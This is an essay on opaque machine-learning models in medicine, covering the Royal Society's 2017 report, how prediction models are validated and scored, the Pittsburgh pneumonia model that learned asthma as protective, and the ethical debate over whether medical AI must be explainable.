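# Black-Box Machine Learning in Medicine: Failures to Generalise, Clinicians' Doubts and the Demand for Explanation

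## Black-box models in medicine and the 2017 Royal Society report

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. In medicine, the examples are scans, tissue slides, heart tracings or patient records with a known diagnosis or outcome. The resulting model is a program that takes a new patient's data and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a mammogram shows cancer or that a patient with pneumonia will die. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can check their predictions against what happened to the patients but cannot readily follow how the model produced them.

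Clinicians and regulators have been slow to accept black-box models, and it is hard to say how much of the trouble comes from the opacity itself. Part of the problem is that a model may do well at the hospital where its developers tested it and badly at the next one, and a doctor who cannot see how it works gets little warning. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (April 2017), a policy report from the UK's national academy of sciences, raised concerns about both opacity and failure to generalise, when image-reading systems had just begun to match specialists in published tests.

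### Training and testing a model

Most medical models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect cases, label each one (disease present or disease absent) and let an algorithm adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. One of the Royal Society's examples was a Google system for diabetic eye disease, which appears in photographs of the back of the eye as bleeding or leaking fluid. Google's researchers trained the system on 128,000 photographs that experts had graded, and it was about as accurate as ophthalmologists.

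A flexible enough model can more or less memorise its training labels, so agreement with them proves little. It can also rely on details that occur in the development data but not in later patients. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, a 2025 paper on prediction methods, describes this failure, which is usually called overfitting. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and score the finished model on those.

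The source of the held-out cases matters a great deal. Internal validation tests a model on unseen cases from the institutions that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on cases from institutions that supplied none. Journals use these terms more loosely. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, a 2012 review, counts even a test on the data used to develop the model as internal validation, so the word "validated" in an abstract can mean very little. External validation is more demanding and less common. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it "an important but often neglected part" of the research.

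### Why a neural network is hard to read

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read how each input changes the output. One example is a short decision tree, which is a flow chart. A hypothetical tree for pneumonia might check whether the patient is over 65, then whether they are taking more than 30 breaths a minute, then whether their blood pressure is low, and recommend admission if at least two answers are yes. A doctor can work through it by hand, see which answer would have changed the result, and object to a branch that makes no medical sense.

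A neural network contains no such questions. The Royal Society explained the difference in a box headed "Why are some machine learning systems 'black boxes'?". A network consists of small computational units arranged in layers. The bottom layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image. Each layer above it detects patterns in the activity of the layer beneath, combines them and passes a signal upwards, until the top layer produces a decision. Training strengthens some connections between units and weakens others. What the network has learned is therefore spread across all the connection strengths, and any single strength seldom corresponds to something a doctor would recognise.

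The box describes networks with potentially "many thousands of layers", far more than networks for medical images normally have. The obstacle to explaining a network's output is less its depth than the difficulty of interpreting its numbers. Anyone with access to the network can inspect all of them, but a list of millions of numbers does not explain why it produced a particular output.

A model can also be a black box because it is kept secret. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, a study for the PHG Foundation, a health-policy charity in Cambridge, Ordish and Hall (2020) distinguish models that a company or a state keeps hidden from models that people cannot understand even when they are fully disclosed. A vendor can keep secret a risk score that any nurse could work out on paper. Publishing the score would make it understandable, but a neural network would remain hard to interpret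 after publication. The Royal Society made the same point about computer code. Reading a learning algorithm's code does not show which features of the data the trained model gives weight to, because the model acquires those weights only in training.

Readability also depends on the reader. Some participants in Ordish and Hall's roundtables disliked the term "black box" because they thought a sufficiently expert observer with enough information could interpret any model in principle. Even if that is true, a doctor on a ward is not such an observer. Models considered easy to understand also deserve a little suspicion. Ordish and Hall cite experiments in which users broadly agreed that decision trees and rule tables are comprehensible, but note that the experimenters relied on the users' own impressions and never tested their understanding. They also cite a warning about linear models, which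 multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In a model of house prices, the weight for the number of rooms can be negative because the model already includes the size of the house, and at a fixed size buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms. Someone who read that weight by itself would conclude that rooms lower the value of houses. The weights for two overlapping blood tests could mislead a doctor in the same way.

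The large language models behind chatbots, which many doctors now consult, are neural networks and therefore black boxes in the same sense. They differ in that they can write fluent reasons for their answers in medical vocabulary. This can easily confuse matters, because those reasons are more output from the same network. The reasons may be medically sound, and a doctor can check whether they are, but the text alone cannot show whether they describe the computation that produced the answer.

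### How to measure whether a model works

Most medical models return a score between 0 and 1. To act on the score, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed cancer and an unnecessary scan are not equally bad, and for this reason *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models*, a 2025 critique of statistical practice, argues that analysts can judge prediction errors only in context.

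Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but never the reverse. Neither figure is very informative alone, since a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, accepts them as descriptive measures only if researchers report both.

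The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three patients with a disease get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients get 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC stays the same at every threshold, while sensitivity and specificity vary: they are 2/3 and 1/2 at a threshold of 0.5, 2/3 and 1 at 0.65, and 1 and 1/2 at 0.3.

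The AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred patients given a risk of 20% will go on to have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk in the example above would leave the AUROC unchanged. The halved risks could affect a doctor's decision about whether a patient needs surgery, and the doctor might not notice the difference.

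What a doctor facing an alert most wants to know is how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on two groups of 1,000 patients.

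| Per 1,000 patients | 30% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 270 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 700 | 990 |
| Of these, flagged | 70 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 270 of 340, about 79% | 9 of 108, about 8% |

The model is the same in both columns. In a specialist clinic, where nearly a third of patients are ill, 79% of its alerts are correct. In a screening programme, it raises eleven false alarms for every true one, and its specificity would have to rise from 90% to nearly 99.8% to get back to 79%. It could still be useful there for ruling the disease out, since only one of the 892 patients it does not flag is ill. A developer who tests a model on a collection with plenty of disease in it, and reports only the AUROC or the sensitivity and specificity, does not show the screening doctor how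 much less reliable the alerts will be.

A decision tree that fits on an index card would raise just as many false alarms if it had the same sensitivity and specificity, so opacity isn't the cause. Clinicians who complain about a black-box model might therefore complain just as much about a transparent one with the same figures.

### What the Royal Society argued in 2017

The Royal Society started its project on machine learning in November 2015, under a working group chaired by Peter Donnelly, director of the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics in Oxford. The report covers many fields, including driverless cars, banking and policing, and uses medicine mostly for examples, so its claim about black boxes is general too. The working group wrote that when a decision has a significant personal or social impact, higher accuracy than the alternatives "may not be enough to generate confidence",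 and that people will want to understand how the system reached its answer.

The report gave three reasons for wanting interpretability. First, interpretability helps people guess how a system will behave in untested situations. We have a fair sense of how other people will act in unfamiliar circumstances, but not of how an algorithm will, because it may analyse a case quite differently and lack the "judgement brakes" implicit in human decisions. In a clinic, the untested case might be a patient with a combination of illnesses that no test set contained. Second, developers can repair a system if they can see why it does badly. The report's example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than clinicians would have expected. Third, society may decide that fairness gives people a right to reasons when an important decision goes against them, and the report found such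 a right implied in the European data protection law then about to take effect.

The report does not make clear that these reasons call for different kinds of information. A doctor worried about unusual patients needs to know how the model behaves in general. A developer hunting for faults needs technical detail, and a patient who has lost a place on a transplant list needs an account of one decision. Ordish and Hall distinguish global interpretability, which concerns the logic of a whole model, from local interpretability, which concerns the features that mattered in a single case. They note that the two need different tools, so a method that satisfies the patient may be useless to the doctor.

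The Royal Society weighed interpretability against a possible loss of accuracy. Hard-coded rules are easier to understand, but opaque methods such as neural networks are often more powerful. The Royal Society also asked whether someone should have to decide openly which to prioritise in a given application and, if so, who. The report gives no figures for the loss of accuracy, in medicine or elsewhere, so the trade-off is best read as a common opinion among engineers at the time, and it still needs to be measured for each task.

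The working group then described ways to get both. Developers could use only readable methods such as decision trees, but an accurate tree may need many thousands of rules, too many for anyone to read. They could also split the task into a chain of models whose intermediate results people can understand. For example, an eye-disease system might first mark the lesions and then grade the disease from those marks. The working group saw a benefit in being able to follow the steps that lead to an output, but cautioned that this approach would not suit every case.

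Or they could build the most accurate system they can and train a second one to explain it. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black-box model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. The report called work in this direction promising but warned that the second model only approximates the first, and so "may fail to explain behaviour or lead to false confidence in some important settings". The second model will sometimes depart from the first. The doctor then reads a sensible reason for an output that the original reached in some other way, and nothing on the screen shows the mismatch. A bad explanation could in that case be worse than none, because a doctor with no explanation at least knows that the reasons are missing.

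Finally, the 2017 report suggested that people might one day talk to a machine and question it about its reasoning, which language models have since made routine. The report cautioned that such a conversation would depend on the system's underlying ability to explain itself, and this applies equally to today's chatbots.

The strongest consideration on the other side is that human decisions are opaque too. Neither AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, nor its human opponent could have explained their moves in detail. The same is true of much of what doctors do, and the report notes that human judgement is prone to bias as well as rich in experience. It concludes that a system should be compared with existing practice, and that a reduction in deaths may be the key fact about it. But the report also says the parallel with Go has limits, because nobody needs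 the reasons behind a move in a game, whereas people do need to be able to hold organisations to account for their decisions. For liability, it mentions, among other options, the Bolam test, which asks whether a reasonable professional would have acted in the same way. The report leaves open how that test would apply to a doctor who followed advice nobody could examine.

### The limits of a held-out test

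If accuracy is to substitute for understanding, it matters a great deal how well developers measure it. The Royal Society identified two limits of the usual practice of splitting data into training and test sets. In the real world, a system may meet data far outside the range of the test set, so its test results no longer apply. Some systems also keep learning after they enter service, so the model in use a year later is not the one that passed the test. According to the report, most systems in use at the time were frozen before release, so the range of the test data was the more pressing problem for medicine in 2017.

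The report's proposed remedies were more research topics than tools. Developers could optimise a system for the worst data it could theoretically encounter, but it would then be too cautious in ordinary conditions. They could instead build systems that compare their surroundings with their training conditions and, if the two do not match, raise an alert or switch to a more careful method.

*AI in health and care* (2019), the Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' note of a workshop for researchers and clinicians, repeats the 2017 report's explanation of black boxes almost word for word. It adds that clinicians need to be confident that a system designed in one area will work in another. One of its examples is an American "AI clinician" that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers built it from 17,000 cases and tried it on the records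 of a further 79,000, a very large test by the standards of the field. The note still cautions that nobody had used the system on patients and that results from American cases might not carry over to other health services.

### What the public told Ipsos MORI

The Royal Society also commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to research what people in Britain thought of machine learning. For *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), the company interviewed a representative sample of 978 people aged 15 and over, face to face in their homes, in January and February 2016. Only 9% had heard of the term "machine learning", but far more knew of particular uses, and 47% had heard of computers that analyse medical records to help diagnose patients.

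Of the respondents, 40% thought the benefits of that medical use outweighed the risks, 30% thought the reverse, and 23% thought them equal. They were more favourable to it than to machine learning in general (29% thought the benefits greater and 29% the risks), and much more favourable than to driverless vehicles (27% and 45%). These are first reactions, since most respondents had first heard the term "machine learning" only a few minutes earlier.

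The largest share of respondents, 32%, said the organisation that the operator and the machine work for should bear the most responsibility when the technology goes wrong. Another 20% chose the manufacturer, 12% the government and 10% the individual operator or user. Only 3% chose the machine. The question did not mention medicine, but if the answers carry over, the public would be much more likely to blame the hospital than the doctor using the machine.

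Ipsos MORI then held longer discussions with 73 people, in weekend workshops in London and Birmingham and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Medical diagnosis won more support than any other use they discussed. But participants drew what the researchers call a clear red line: a human doctor had to review and decide on the final diagnosis and treatment plan, and tell the patient. Most were sceptical about using machines in mental health, and doubted that a computer could take in a person's circumstances. The Royal Society reported that, across all the uses, people wanted proper validation and testing, strong evidence of safety, and some human involvement wherever the stakes were high.

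Participants also asked for explanations, but mainly outside medicine. Groups in Oxford and Birmingham wanted a decision "unpicked" when they imagined an applicant being refused a mortgage. The applicant would want to know which criterion they had failed, and whether a glitch was turning down lots of people. The same participants showed little interest in how a health algorithm worked so long as it was accurate and a doctor stayed in charge. "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot," one person in Birmingham said of machine learning in general. These views make it harder to cite the public in support of explainable medical AI. They may partly reflect the materials, though, since people who have just heard that a machine works have less reason to ask how. Ipsos MORI had introduced the subject with a breast cancer model from Stanford that measured 6,642 features of the tissue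 where pathologists had looked at three, and had told participants that it performed better than humans.

The survey also included a small experiment on human oversight. Half the sample imagined a computer that invests their retirement savings automatically, and the other half imagined the same computer with an adviser who must authorise each investment. Without the adviser, 24% were comfortable. With the adviser, 34% were comfortable, but 62% were still uncomfortable. Ipsos MORI did not run a medical version, so the result may not apply to medicine.

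Later polling also suggests that people are more comfortable with some uses of AI than others, although the questions differ too much to show a trend. In two polls of about 1,100 adults each in spring 2025, Ipsos' *Britons are open to the use of AI in the NHS* (2025) found 61% comfortable with AI that reminds patients to book follow-up appointments, and 48% with AI that helps identify people at increased risk of chronic illness.

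Ipsos MORI and the Royal Society surveyed the public and did not sample clinicians, so the figures cannot show what a radiologist or an intensive-care nurse thinks of an opaque model, or why one might ignore it. The red line that workshop participants drew protects patients only if doctors can tell good advice from bad when the machine gives no usable reasons, and the 2016 research did not test whether they can.

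## The pneumonia model and the arguments for and against explanation

The pneumonia model that the Royal Society mentioned in 2017 came from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it was more accurate than the simpler models they tried. But one of the simpler models had learned that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. The researchers assumed the network had learned the same, so they decided not to test it on patients. They found the problem before anyone had used the network to make a decision, so no patient was harmed. The case has become a standard example in arguments about black-box models, and both sides can use it.

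### The Pittsburgh project

The project was meant to save money. Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). If a model could pick out the patients in little danger, doctors could send them home with antibiotics.

The first dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so this was internal validation.

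One of the models was a set of if-then rules, found by a program that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule labelled patients low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. When the program treated a death in the low-risk group as no worse than a false alarm, its rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only by labelling almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When it treated such a death as thirty times worse, the rules labelled 35% of patients low-risk, and 1% of those died. The project's clinicians considered that about right. They also hoped for a model simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper.

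*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same patients. These included the rules, a neural network with about 600 connection strengths, and logistic regression, a linear model that turns its weighted total into a probability. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The paper already listed the network's "black-box nature" as a weakness, because it was hard to inspect what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

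Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that one of the rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model meant to decide who could safely stay at home would have picked out these patients, even though intensive care was the reason for their lower death rate.

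The team found the asthma pattern in the rules, not in the network, and reasoned that the more accurate network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive care, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home, and nobody would have seen the problem in the rules. The team went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

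Some of this depends on an account that Caruana, who worked on the project, gave twenty years later. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. The pattern is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients. The intensive-care explanation is medically plausible, but the reanalysis could not test it because the listed inputs do not include where in the hospital each patient was treated.

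The 1997 paper states the assumption that fails for patients with asthma. All the patients in the data were in hospital, so the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had presumably received the same intensive treatment as those in the training set. Even a model that predicted hospital deaths perfectly would have contained the error.

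### How an additive model shows the error

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as the opaque methods but that a doctor could still read and correct. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Logistic regression has the same form, but its curves must be straight lines, while the additive model's can bend to fit the data. The training procedure fits the single-input curves first, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that interact. For pneumonia it kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving the model 56 terms in total. A doctor can view each single-input term as a graph and each pair as a heat map.

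If the baseline risk is 10%, the score starts at −2.2 in log odds. The age curve adds about 0.35 for an 86-year-old, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other terms sum to zero, the total is about −0.85, a risk of 30%. The doctor can see how much each input contributed, and the contributions add up exactly to the score, which a post-hoc explanation of a neural network does not guarantee.

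The asthma graph is below zero for patients with asthma, and a doctor can see at once that something is wrong. The doctor can delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not shift the model's average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients. A neural network has no single number for asthma that anyone could change in this way.

The new value has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. The corrected model would also probably do slightly worse on the held-out patients, because the asthmatics among them did die less often. A team that chose models by AUROC alone would therefore reject the correction.

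The graphs also showed other faults in both the model and the data. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier or more intensive care. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern, although the project had readable models. The heart-rate curve looked strange because the database recorded 91% of heart rates as zero, meaning either normal or not measured, and contained no readings between 40 and 120.

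The curves also make it easy to speculate about causes. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might change people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor, though the jump may also be noise. They warn against interpreting the curves as causal, since adding or removing one input can change the curves for others.

A model of this kind can also be too large to check in full. The same paper applied the method to readmissions within 30 days at a large hospital, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The resulting model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers did not attempt to go through them all. Instead, they looked at individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to the risk. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, mostly because of frequent recent hospital stays, including 19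 in the past year. This explains one prediction clearly, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could still go unnoticed.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

On one of the project's two datasets, a model people could read was almost as accurate as the 1990s network. The dataset covered 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and the models predicted death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 that a set of 35 if-then rules had an AUROC of 0.851, against 0.863 for the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Caruana and colleagues describe the network as far more accurate than logistic regression on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training patients, but it had scored 0.829 with only 800. Extra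 data should not normally make a model worse, and Cooper and colleagues suspected the way they had selected its inputs. On this evidence, the loss in AUROC from using a readable model was closer to 0.01 than to 0.09.

The 2015 paper gives these AUROCs for newer methods:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
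| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate at predicting pneumonia outcomes and practically tied for the most accurate at predicting readmission. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but a conference talk on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data.

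An even simpler model appears to have come from the same records. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data from 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 that the rule also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the second dataset, an external validation that the network did not receive.

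Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, generalises from results of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that people who attach explanations to black-box models are likely to "perpetuate bad practices" and should build interpretable models in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. If so, the supposed trade-off may partly reflect how little effort developers have put into interpretable models.

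Rudin also proposed a rule, restated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black-box model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. According to the 2021 paper, this would probably rule out black boxes almost entirely. Developers can show that every interpretable model they tried did worse, but they can hardly prove that no other would do about as well. A requirement to make a serious attempt at an interpretable model and publish the comparison would be easier to meet, and would still catch developers who never tried.

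The pneumonia task also suited an interpretable model because the inputs were 46 measurements that doctors already understood, such as age and temperature. A chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. Rudin gives examples in computer vision where interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes, so her argument is not limited to tables of measurements. But success on pneumonia records is weak evidence that such models would work on scans.

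The philosophers Durán and Jongsma object that interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI. This is hard to defend for the pneumonia data, since an interpretable model performed about as well. But it could well be true of a task where the useful pattern is too complicated for anyone to follow.

Cooper and colleagues argued in a 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, that even a small gain in accuracy could matter if enough patients were involved. At one decision threshold, their network would have admitted 292 of 686 test patients, where doctors had admitted 406. They put the possible saving at about $1.5 billion a year across the United States, in 1994 dollars. But the estimate compares the network with the doctors, not with the 35 rules, so it does not measure what hospitals would lose by choosing the readable model. Also, 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent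 home had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home, an assumption already shown to be wrong for patients with asthma.

### Arguments for requiring an explanation

The pneumonia case gives the most direct support to the argument from hidden errors:

1. A model can predict accurately for held-out patients and still be dangerous for some patients in use.
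2. A held-out test cannot reveal the danger if the test patients share the pattern that causes it.
3. People with medical knowledge can spot such a pattern if they can read the model.
4. So doctors should not rely on a model for serious decisions unless somebody can read it.

In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

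The asthma rule makes the first two premises very hard to dispute. The third is only partly true, because the project's members missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. The conclusion also depends on the premise that reading the model is the only way to find the problem, which isn't always true. Somebody could have taken a patient's record, changed "asthma" from no to yes, and watched the network's prediction fall. A team could run that check on all 46 inputs in an afternoon. It gets much harder with combinations of inputs, and harder still with images, where the tester has to think of the right change to make.

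The additive pneumonia model illustrates the Royal Society's argument that people who can read a model are better at guessing how it will treat unfamiliar patients. Its predicted risk drops for patients over 100, of whom the data contained very few. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably an artefact, and the wide error bars on the graph support this. A doctor treating a 103-year-old could see the problem and ignore that part of the score, but a black box would give the doctor only a reassuringly low score.

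Other arguments concern what doctors owe their patients. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* examines them under four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A doctor who recommends an operation should be able to say why, but one passing on a black box's output may have no reason to give beyond the model's record. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, point out that better models make this problem worse. If AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to align their judgements with them, even when nobody can meaningfully understand how the systems work and doctors therefore cannot justify their advice in the ordinary way.

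Consent raises a similar problem, because a patient must understand what matters to the decision, and that may include the basis of the recommendation. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that the patient needs to know the alternatives, with their risks and side effects, and that a doctor can supply these without being able to explain the algorithm. If a system ranks cancer treatments by how long they extend life, and the doctor presents only the top result, a patient who would rather suffer less loses a choice, even if the system is transparent. This argument is convincing for a choice between treatments. It helps less when a model has put a patient low on a list for an intensive-care bed, because that patient has no options to weigh and wants to know the reason for the ranking.

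On one view, we can hold people responsible only for what they understand, so nobody is properly to blame when a doctor follows a black-box model and it is wrong. Durán and Jongsma answer that we hold doctors responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though doctors could not fully explain how the scanners work. The comparison is fair for the doctor, but engineers understand how a scanner makes an image and can trace a fault, whereas a network's developers may be unable to say why it failed for a particular patient. Hospitals and legislators can still decide in advance who is legally liable for such failures, but the patient's family might never learn what went wrong.

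### Arguments against requiring one

Critics of the demand for explanation often cite the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. These critics conclude that doctors should require evidence that something works and treat an explanation of how it works as a bonus.

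The best reply is that the history is right but the evidence was different. Doctors have seen aspirin relieve pain in patients, and trials have compared outcomes for the women who had each operation. The Pittsburgh network had only predicted outcomes in old records, and nobody had tested what would happen if doctors acted on its predictions. Aspirin is also the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local habits, such as whether staff write down a normal heart rate or leave it blank. The comparison with drugs therefore supports opaque models that have been tested the way drugs are, but it gives little support to a model whose only evidence is a good AUROC.

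Durán and Jongsma offer a more systematic defence, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if the doctor cannot follow the process. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulation:

- developers have checked the system against known solutions and against real data
- its results survive changes to the model's assumptions
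- systems of its kind have a record of success or failure
- experts have judged it sound

Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it has these credentials, staff may trust the dose it gives.

They also have an argument against transparency. Suppose a hospital uses a second algorithm to explain a black box that classifies skin cancers, and the second algorithm reports that the size and colour of the mole mattered. The second algorithm may have left out something important, so somebody has to vouch for it too, just as somebody had to vouch for the black box. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal, because an additive model needs no second algorithm. The paper is also not quite consistent, since it says at the outset that reliabilism does not require transparency, and later describes transparency as necessary, though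 not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

Measured against the four signs, the Pittsburgh network had good predictions on held-out cases and no record of use to count against it. The experts objected only because they had read the asthma rule in another model. A reliabilist could answer that the network reliably predicted deaths among hospital patients, which was the wrong question, and that proper validation would have tested it on patients who stayed at home. That is a good answer, but it makes validation much harder than scoring held-out records. Cooper and colleagues had already noted in 1997 that the ideal experiment, sending patients home at random, would be unethical.

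A system's reliability also depends on where it is used. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. A doctor at a third hospital would need some reason to think that either record applied there.

A reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both trust the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument persuasive but still see reasons for fear, starting with the difference between being justified in believing a result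 and being justified in acting on it. On this point the two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Durán and Jongsma also want doctors to weigh each recommendation and discuss it with the patient.

A narrower objection is that current explanations, though useful to developers, cannot show whether a single decision is sound. A post-hoc explanation can depart from the model without any sign of it, as the Royal Society warned, so a doctor cannot tell whether it holds for a particular patient. If the doctor had an independent way of telling, the explanation would be unnecessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey consistent with this view, which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users. Supporters can reply that a rough explanation may still expose a gross mistake, for example if it highlights the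 corner of an X-ray instead of the lung. They can also point to interpretable models, whose explanations are exact. But even an exact explanation can be misread. The additive model shows precisely how much asthma lowered a patient's score, and a doctor who had never heard about the intensive-care effect might conclude that asthma made the patient safer.

### The charge of a double standard

Human judgement is opaque too, as the Royal Society acknowledged, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be the real cause of the judgement. Zerilli and colleagues, cited by Durán and Jongsma, reject the idea that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and doubt that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. If hospitals accept opaque judgement from people, refusing it from a more accurate machine seems arbitrary.

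Doctors and networks differ in some relevant ways, however. Medical schools and licensing boards have much more experience of how doctors go wrong than of how networks do. A doctor can also answer a follow-up question ("would you still operate if she were eighty?"), and even an imperfect answer may reveal a misunderstanding. I suspect scale matters more than either of these differences.

A doctor's blind spots affect that doctor's patients, and a colleague asked for a second opinion will probably have different ones. If a hospital chain installs one model everywhere, the same blind spots can affect patients at every hospital. The Pittsburgh network, for example, might have made the same mistake about asthma in all 78 hospitals if they had installed it.

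This supports checking a model more thoroughly than we check any one doctor, and reading the model is one way to do that, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions must be explained. Nor does it answer the critics' main point. If a black-box model saves more lives than the doctors it would assist, more patients will die if it is refused, and supporters of explanation have to say what patients gain from refusing it. One answer is that patients benefit from the decisions doctors make with a model, which depend on more than its accuracy. A slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

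### What evidence could settle

To test that empirical claim, researchers would have to give some doctors an interpretable model and others a more accurate black box, then compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing the two models' AUROCs is not enough to test it.

The dispute about accuracy is also empirical, but measuring small differences takes a very large number of patients. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 1997 how many they would need to distinguish logistic regression's error rate from those of the other methods. The estimates ranged from about 27,000 to 2.6 million and averaged about 450,000. A fair test would also need developers to put as much work into the interpretable model as into the black box, and to try both at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the difference is still too small to detect in hundreds of thousands of patients, a hospital loses little accuracy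 by choosing the interpretable model.

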